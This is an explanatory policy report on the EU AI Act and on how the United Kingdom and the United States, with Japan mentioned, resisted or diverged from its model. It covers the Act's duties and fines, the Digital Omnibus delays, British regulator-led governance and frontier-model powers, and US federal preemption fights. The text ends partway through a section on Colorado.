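# Resistance to the EU AI Act model in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan

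## The EU AI Act and how it was expected to spread

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence. It is horizontal regulation, meaning one law covers AI in every sector, and it sets stricter duties where AI could do more harm. When it entered into force on 1 August 2024, many officials and scholars expected other countries to pass similar laws, as several had done after the EU passed its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2016. Three large economies took different approaches. The United Kingdom decided in a 2023 white paper to leave AI to its existing regulators. In 2025, the US federal government rejected EU-style rules outright, and Japan passed an AI Promotion Act that carries no penalties. By December 2026 all three governments wanted stronger powers over frontier models, the most capable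 general-purpose AI models of their time, but none was modelling those powers on the EU's law.

### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates others and leaves most alone. The European Commission's guide to the law lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

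High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. They include safety components of products such as lifts or toys, and systems used for sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, build in activity logs, write detailed documentation, allow for human oversight and reach a high level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Transparency duties are lighter. Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must label deepfakes. Spam filters, video games and most other AI systems in use in Europe face no new rules.

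The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. These duties apply whatever a developer's customers build with the model.

The table takes its dates from the Commission's guide and its maximum fines from the text of the Act. The fines for breaking the bans are from *Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, those for other duties on AI systems are from *Article 99*, and those for general-purpose models are from *Article 101*. Percentages are of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, or the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. For general-purpose models, the higher figure applies to developers of every size.

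| Duties | Apply from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest ban | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

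As of December 2026, the best-known part of the Act, its rules for high-risk systems, does not yet bind anyone. The EU postponed these rules through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to start. The amendments delayed the rules for listed uses by sixteen months and those for regulated products by a year. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the EU postponed the rules because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies.

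The Omnibus mainly postponed the Act's requirements, but it also cut some. Companies must now take measures to support "AI literacy" among their staff, but no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of it. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028. The definition of "safety component" is also narrower and excludes AI that only assists users or makes a product more efficient.

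Some of the amendments made the law stricter. They added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. With some exceptions, it now has sole charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it can impose daily penalty payments on companies that defy it.

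### Two test cases

When an employer screens job applicants with AI, the software's developer is the provider and the employer is the "deployer". The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a bank using a CV-screening tool. The Act's annex of high-risk uses, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a tool that ranks applicants as high-risk even if a recruiter can override it, because the ranking is still a main input to the decision. Software that only schedules interviews or checks a lawyer's bar membership is not subject to the high-risk duties.

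The provider of the ranking tool must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems before selling it, and must enter it in an EU database. Under the Act's assessment rules, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring systems check their own compliance, so no outside inspector has to approve the tool. Once it is in use, the employer must have a person oversee it, and both companies must report serious incidents.

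These rules start to apply in December 2027, but the Omnibus leaves a sizeable gap. A private employer's tool that was on the market before that date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The other test case is a developer that releases a very capable general-purpose model. It must already document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) that a developer with no base in the EU must also appoint a representative there.

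Developers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with very advanced capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology changes. The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

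The developer does not need a licence or other approval before release, but since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order corrections and impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the risks that these developers have to address.

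### Why people expected it to spread

A legal transplant is a rule or legal model that one jurisdiction adopts from another. The Brussels effect is broader because it includes EU rules that spread without foreign legislation. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules to their products worldwide because that is cheaper than making two versions. In its de jure form, other states pass similar laws. The GDPR spread in both ways. Apple and Google applied its standards well beyond Europe, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

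Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", set out the conditions for it. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises them. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to make and enforce good rules, and a preference for strict ones. Producers must find it hard to move their business out of that market (inelasticity) and hard or expensive to treat it separately from the rest of the world (non-divisibility).

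*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the fullest attempt to apply these conditions to AI. It tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the EU's AI regime. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the de facto form especially among large US technology companies with high-risk systems. The likely cases included medical devices and some worker-management systems. Their argument depended on the cost of "early forking". If compliance requires a basic change at the start of development, a company has to either maintain two products in parallel or sell the compliant one everywhere. The effect seemed less likely for credit scoring because its markets are more regional.

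They saw four ways the de jure form could spread. Governments might admire the EU's blueprint, encounter it in international negotiations, come under pressure from firms that already complied, or want smoother trade with Europe. The trade incentive made countries with close commercial ties to the EU particularly likely to follow, so by this reasoning the United Kingdom should have been among the first.

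Siegmann and Anderljung made this forecast in August 2022, when the Act was still a draft, two years before it was final and a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal did not yet contain separate duties for general-purpose models, but they foresaw that negotiators might add some and thought that such models could also spread EU rules abroad.

### The case against

Marco Almada and Anca Radu, legal scholars at the University of Luxembourg, argued in 2024 that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with a template taken from product safety law, and that this template is too narrow for the job. As Crum reports their view, the Act might still become a global standard, but it would then spread a method that fails at its stated purpose.

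That template also depends on institutions that other countries may lack. EU product law works through European standards organisations, officially designated assessors and national market authorities. A government that copied only the text would have a list of duties but no organisations to specify what they require. Even the EU could not get all of these institutions ready on time, as the Omnibus shows.

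Crum objects for a different reason, arguing that the model of one rule-setter and many followers may not fit AI. Privacy law dealt with harms that lawmakers already understood, whereas the risks of AI are deeply uncertain. The AI market may also turn out less concentrated than the market for internet platforms, where a few very large companies applied EU rules worldwide. Crum considers the Act largely procedural and open-ended, more like one experiment among several than a finished standard. Under this "experimentalist" theory, governments watch one another and copy what seems to work, and the EU learns from others as much as they learn from it.

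Crum's argument is also a forecast, made when it was too early to measure the Act's influence. But it fits the Omnibus fairly well, because within two years the EU was revising its own model in the light of experience.

### What has happened since

Few countries have copied the Act. In a survey that appears to date from 2025, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. But Canada's bill had already lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's had passed the Senate but not the lower house, and industry had secured weaker rules for some high-risk systems. Peru had laws that echoed the Act, though analysts doubted that it had the means to enforce them. Norway was incorporating the Act itself, but it routinely adopts much of the EU's single-market law, so its decision is weak evidence of the Act's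 appeal.

South Korea is harder to classify. Its AI Basic Act of December 2024 uses the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency, but the largest fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), and developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with no compulsory outside audit.

Bologa blames the lack of imitators on complexity, poor timing and upfront cost. She writes that start-ups must pay auditors before they launch, but this is true only of some products. The provider of the hiring tool described above assesses itself, although the documentation is still a real expense.

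De facto spread is harder to judge, partly because people confuse it with the Act's legal reach. The duties for general-purpose models bind any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. A US or British company that uses AI to assess candidates in the EU may also come under the hiring rules, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. Like any exporter, these companies must obey EU law when they operate in the EU. The de facto Brussels effect begins when a company extends the same protection to people outside the EU, such as job applicants in Ohio or Osaka.

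The rules for hiring tools have not yet taken effect, so the central part of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast, on high-risk systems, is still untested.

The best evidence for frontier models is the code of practice that independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025. The voluntary code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and gives developers a practical way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

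Those signatures show that most leading US developers preferred cooperating with their European regulator to fighting it. It is less clear whether the code changed what they do elsewhere. Testing for dangerous capabilities is hard to confine to one region because the same underlying model usually serves every market, which is the sort of indivisibility Bradford described. Developers can much more easily switch off labels and user notices outside Europe. Several signatories had also published safety frameworks before the code existed, so the EU is not solely responsible for their testing.

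### What "resistance" can mean

Few governments have copied the EU model, but not all the others are resisting it. Some have simply not adopted it. New Zealand, for example, relies on its existing consumer and data laws, which does not necessarily imply hostility to the EU. Open rejection is a declared policy against EU-style rules, and may include pressing the EU to weaken its own, as the Trump administration has done. Selective borrowing means adopting some of the EU's concepts and leaving the rest, as South Korea did.

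A government can also arrive at similar rules for its own reasons. After an accident at home, for example, it might require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and that rule could closely resemble the EU's without being based on it. Determining whether a government borrowed from the Act requires evidence of how its law was written, such as whether the drafters worked from the EU text, reused its categories, or wanted to ease trade with Europe. A government may also reject the Act in public while its officials borrow from it.

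## The United Kingdom's reliance on existing regulators

While the EU AI Act was still a draft, Britain's Conservative government chose to rely on existing regulators. By 2024 both main parties accepted that the most capable models would probably need binding rules of their own, but Parliament has not yet passed any.

### How the 2023 framework works

The government set out its policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 29 March 2023. Ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In their example, a chatbot that summarises a long article poses very different risks from one that gives medical advice.

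The white paper describes AI by two characteristics instead of giving it a fixed legal definition. A system is "adaptable" if it finds patterns and makes decisions in ways its programmers did not directly foresee, and "autonomous" if it can act without a person's express intent or oversight. Regulators can interpret these terms to suit their own fields. A loose description will not go out of date as quickly as a legal definition, but two regulators may disagree about whether a product counts as AI.

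The framework rests on five principles. The hiring examples in the table are illustrations of how they might apply to software that ranks CVs.

| Principle | General meaning | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | The system works reliably and resists attack | Applicants cannot raise their rank with hidden text |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | People can find out when and how an organisation uses AI | Applicants know that software ranks them |
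| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights | The software does not mark down older applicants for their age |
| Accountability and governance | Someone identifiable answers for the system | The employer puts a named manager in charge of it |
| Contestability and redress | People can challenge harmful decisions | A rejected applicant can ask a person to look again |

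Existing regulators apply the principles. The principles are soft law, so they give regulators no new powers and companies no new duties. An employer that ignores the transparency principle but complies with data protection law faces no penalty.

Central government monitors how the system works as a whole. It assesses risks across the economy, looks for gaps between regulators, supports trials of new products under regulators' supervision, and tries to keep British rules compatible with foreign ones. In 2022 the government proposed only a small coordinating role for itself. It expanded this role after many respondents asked for more, but ruled out a new AI regulator.

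The government also expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, after regulators had tried them out and "when parliamentary time allows". It would drop the plan if the framework worked without the duty. Parliament has still not created it.

### Why the government did not legislate

The United Kingdom chose to rely on existing regulators mainly for the sake of speed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that new "rigid and onerous legislative requirements on businesses could hold back AI innovation" and would make it harder to respond to later advances. It also argued that regulators who already knew their sectors could best judge AI's risks there.

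The government also had a competitive motive. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, wrote in the foreword that Britain was free to choose its own approach after leaving the EU, and hoped it would attract foreign AI companies.

Yet the government saw a similar problem to the EU. Businesses had told it that they faced a patchwork of legal requirements, and that the lack of rules across sectors created uncertainty. The EU responded with a law that applies across sectors, while Britain tried to get consistency by asking many regulators to follow the same principles. Britain's approach is quicker to set up and easier to change, but it depends on the regulators having the time, money and legal powers to carry it out.

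### Screening applicants under British law

No British regulator is responsible specifically for hiring software, such as programs that rank job applicants. The two most relevant regulators are the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act 2010, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, questioned both, it noted that their remits include AI but that neither focuses exclusively on it.

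The Equality Act bans discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics, whether or not it is deliberate. Software that marks applicants down for gaps in employment, for example, may disadvantage women who have taken time out to raise children. The employer then has to justify the practice, even if another company wrote the software. Data protection law also requires the employer to handle applicants' personal data fairly, and adds safeguards when software makes the decision.

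The law requires much less before the employer uses the tool. The employer will normally have to write a data protection impact assessment, because ranking applicants is a risky use of personal data. But no AI-specific rule requires the employer or the supplier to test the tool for accuracy and bias, enter it in a public register or prepare technical documentation beforehand. The EU will require the supplier to do all three from December 2027.

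British enforcement therefore depends heavily on complaints. A rejected applicant can take the employer to a tribunal, but must first suspect that something went wrong. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, and that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. In hiring, the employer carries most of the legal risk, although the supplier knows far more about how the system ranks applicants.

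### The main objection and the 2024 reply

Critics thought the framework would leave gaps between regulators, give them no new powers to fill those gaps, and offer little redress to people harmed. The government had partly conceded this in the white paper, where it warned that existing law might not sufficiently address some of AI's risks.

The government replied in February 2024 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise, asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, and set up a central team to monitor risks across sectors. It also promised a steering committee of officials and regulators. These steps dealt more with coordination and skills than with powers or redress.

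The funding was small. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 regulators have responsibilities for AI, so an even split of the £10 million would have given each less than £800,000. In February 2026 regulators were still telling Parliament that they needed more funding and closer cooperation.

A House of Commons committee also examined the framework before the 2024 election. Regulators assured the committee that they were well placed to deal with AI, and the committee welcomed a government review of whether regulators needed new powers. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin read the committee as suggesting that the whole approach was unravelling. That seems too strong, since a government that meant to keep the framework and repair it would also order such a review.

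The reply conceded more on highly capable general-purpose models. Such a model may underlie products in medicine, banking and education, so no sector's regulator oversees its developer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations that build these models. It accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but said Britain would legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

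Under the conditions that Gilbert + Tobin quotes, the government would act only if existing safeguards were inadequate and a targeted remedy was available. Ministers would also have to doubt that all the relevant developers would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and find that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.

### Labour's delayed AI bill

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The Conservatives had considered similar rules, and Labour's proposal left the 2023 framework in place for everything else.

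The bill has not appeared. In evidence to the UK Parliament's human rights committee, a witness reported rumours that even the consultation on it had slipped into the new year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. Such a bill would not have changed anything for the employer with the hiring tool.

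Relations with Washington may have added to the delay. In February 2025 Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. On 18 September 2025 the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In it they stated a shared intention to pursue AI policies that favour innovation, though the deal is not legally binding and does not forbid Britain to regulate. A British law on frontier developers would fall mostly on American companies. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal over wider trade disputes, showing that it was willing to use the deal as leverage. But the bill was already late when the two governments signed, so the deal cannot explain the original delay.

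### The AI Security Institute

While the bill was delayed, the AI Security Institute did much of the government's work on frontier models. The Conservatives founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it in 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, who look for dangerous capabilities in advanced models and test developers' safeguards. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

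The institute depends on developers' consent. In his statement in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) described several weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. The phrase suggests that Britain could lose this access and that Washington has some influence over whether it does.

Voluntary cooperation let Britain start testing models within months, without waiting for a law, and companies may speak more openly to researchers who cannot fine them. It works less well when a company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe, because the company has the final say.

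### Two parliamentary reports

In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees concluded that Britain needed new legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September and called existing law "patchy and confused". Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that British laws covering AI apply mainly once someone is using a system. Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of any they consider too dangerous.

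The committee asked for a single AI regulator and a law with duties that rise with risk. The law would ban some uses and require prior approval for some high-risk systems. The proposal closely resembles the EU AI Act and could be stricter on prior approval, since the EU lets suppliers of hiring tools assess themselves. The resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing than it seems, because the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that no country's approach to AI was yet fit for purpose, which presumably includes the EU's.

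The government's reply was due by 14 November. Three days later it had still not appeared, and human rights and technology campaigners wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to protest. They asked for a law with binding duties on everyone from developers to users, an independent regulator, and ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

The second report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and dealt with frontier models. The committee praised the AI Security Institute and wanted to protect the cooperation the institute relies on. But it found ten gaps in the rules, including no legal right of access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment.

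### Releasing a frontier model in Britain

The committee's list covers most of the frontier test case. A developer can release a very capable general-purpose model in Britain without giving the AI Security Institute access to it, producing evidence that it is safe, or reporting incidents afterwards. Ordinary law still applies, including data protection and copyright. The developer may also test the model and report incidents to comply with EU law, which benefits British users even though their government chose not to adopt the same rules.

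Narayan has suggested that British law is already stricter than this. At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, he argued that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, and declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Lawyers interviewed for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) disagreed, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating. Copyright law exposes developers who train on unlicensed material to lawsuits from the copyright owners, but it does not ban them from developing models. It is also a poor safety rule for models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

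The case for binding rules now looks strong by the conditions the government set in 2024. Narayan told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage AI's risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models or disclosure of incidents, and that the government lacks the powers to fill those gaps.

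Ministers have moved some way towards legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October. He also told developers not to release systems that they could not adequately control, though for now this is only a request. The government has rejected a more drastic proposal, Sobel's private bill to ban artificial superintelligence, although more than 70 MPs and peers supported it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

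### New powers through a cybersecurity bill

The government chose to act through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. It amends regulations that Britain made in 2018 to implement an EU directive, so Britain's cybersecurity law, unlike its AI policy, derives from EU law.

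An amendment paper published by the UK Parliament shows that Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had already proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services, in order to find out whether the bill covered generative models.

On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

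Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, reads it more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order the companies to run their own tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could be covered as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. The two accounts are compatible, since inspection is one way to investigate an incident. How far the powers go will depend on the secondary legislation.

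The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill and planning to table another amendment.

If the clause works as Smith describes, an American developer whose frontier model runs in British power stations might have to open it to British inspectors. But the clause appears to apply only when an essential service uses a model, so ministers would still lack a general power to examine every frontier model before release.

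Enforcing an order against a company with no British base could also be difficult. Other amendments to the bill, tabled in August, may be more practical. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reported that the amendments would let a senior minister, on national security grounds, order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier or to disable its products. These powers are adapted from those Britain used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G networks. They apply to the British customer, so they do not require the foreign supplier's cooperation.

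Smith objects that the government introduced the AI clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps a single day for debate, which is a fair complaint about powers this wide. She also warns that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose access to them because of regulation. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI law of its own, so other laws or commercial decisions must explain much of the delay. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better starting point for estimating how much the AI Act reduces access, though other EU laws probably contribute to the difference.

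### Burnham's international plan

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and that people must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and is kept from people who would misuse it.

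Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. At home, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences. A dedicated AI bill would come only after agreement on international principles.

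A sensible argument for that order is that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, beyond the ordinary reach of British law, and Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a developer could more easily withhold a model from it. But Britain would then have to wait for other governments before setting its own rules. The guardrails on incident reporting and independent checks resemble duties that the EU already imposes on developers of the most capable models, but as international principles they would not bind companies until governments wrote them into law.

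Burnham's plan offers less to rejected job applicants. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that the new government had disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which designed the 2023 framework. The AI measures announced since then mostly concern frontier models and cyberattacks. Employers that use AI to rank applicants still answer to the same regulators, under much the same laws, as when the white paper came out.

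## The US federal government's rejection of EU-style rules

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States had no federal law like the EU AI Act. It had an executive order, a set of instructions to federal agencies, that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The order dealt with privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption, but it applied mainly to the government itself, according to AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Its main requirement for AI companies was that developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

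Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and directed agencies to undo actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way. It also called for an action plan within 180 days and put no new duties on companies.

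### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: to keep American AI the world standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and use it to create jobs.

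Vance made two arguments against regulation, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over millions of customers, but the same cost may put a start-up out of business, so rules aimed at powerful firms can end up protecting them. He also said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

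Vance had less to say about safety. He told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as saying that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He did not dismiss every safety concern, but he clearly ranked them below building power plants and chip factories.

Vance also warned that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said the United States would not accept it. He criticised two EU laws by name: the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

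*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", in which companies may build what they like and the law deals with harms as they appear. That approach works well when harms are small and reversible, but it is a weaker guide to frontier models, where one serious failure could do great damage.

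The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a three-way rift between a hands-off United States, a Europe that regulates AI and a China that backs its own technology companies. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity to deal with the risks of fast-improving models.

### How accurate was the speech?

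Vance was partly right about the GDPR. Several American news sites blocked European readers when it took effect in 2018, and compliance is a greater burden for small firms. But the largest fines have gone to large companies, including €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023. He was less accurate about the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content and the largest ones to assess and reduce wider risks, such as those to elections. It does not ban lawful posts for being false, although critics argue that the risk duties push platforms towards removing them.

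Neither of these is an AI law, and the speech offered no evidence about the AI Act. Little existed, because the Act's first bans had applied for only nine days and its duties for general-purpose models were six months away. The argument about incumbents fits the Act's strictest duties for models less well than other parts of the Act, because those duties start at a level of computing that only well-funded developers can afford. It fits better for products such as CV-ranking software, where a small company will have to meet the same basic requirements as a multinational, with simpler paperwork at best.

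Vance credited the "open regulatory environment" for America's large share of AI investment. That may be part of the explanation, but the country also has most of the leading cloud companies and chip designers, and far more venture capital than Europe.

### The declaration

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's non-binding declaration, which called for AI that is inclusive, safe and sustainable. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Washington published no detailed explanation, so Vance's speech is the best guide to its reasons. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) interprets the speech as placing innovation above both regulation and international accords. If so, the United States objected to governing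 AI internationally, while Britain objected to gaps in the declaration.

### From speech to policy

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, contained more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI systems to allies, and a search for federal rules that hinder AI. Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funding, and American diplomats were to oppose burdensome rules in international bodies. The plan kept some government oversight, since a Commerce Department centre was to test frontier models for national security risks.

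The administration put pressure on the EU at the same time. Ten days after Vance's speech, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules burdened American companies. That spring, US diplomats objected to the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In December 2025 the US trade representative named European companies, including Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, that might face restrictions in retaliation for EU regulation. The State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

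Most of this pressure concerned taxes, online content and competition law. It may have contributed to the EU's decision to delay its high-risk rules, but European companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the EU had its own reason because the technical standards were late.

### The attempts at preemption

American states can pass their own AI laws unless federal law preempts, or overrides, them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation in a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that November, as *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported, but failed to get a preemption provision into the annual defence bill.

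Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Because a president cannot preempt state law by executive order, the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also called for a draft federal law.

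Congress has several models to choose from. One is a draft released in June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

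OpenAI proposed a different approach, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the frontier-model rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, and only then preempt the state laws. Developers would benefit even if the rules stayed the same, because they would answer to one authority.

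By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). More members than before were willing to regulate AI development, but *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) predicted slow progress, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus while Trump remained opposed. No preemption bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the state laws still stand.

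### Colorado and the screening of applicants

Colorado came closest to the EU's approach to high-risk systems. Its 2024 law used similar terms, including "high-risk" systems and "deployers", and covered important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required deployers to assess a system's impact. The governor expressed misgivings when he signed it.

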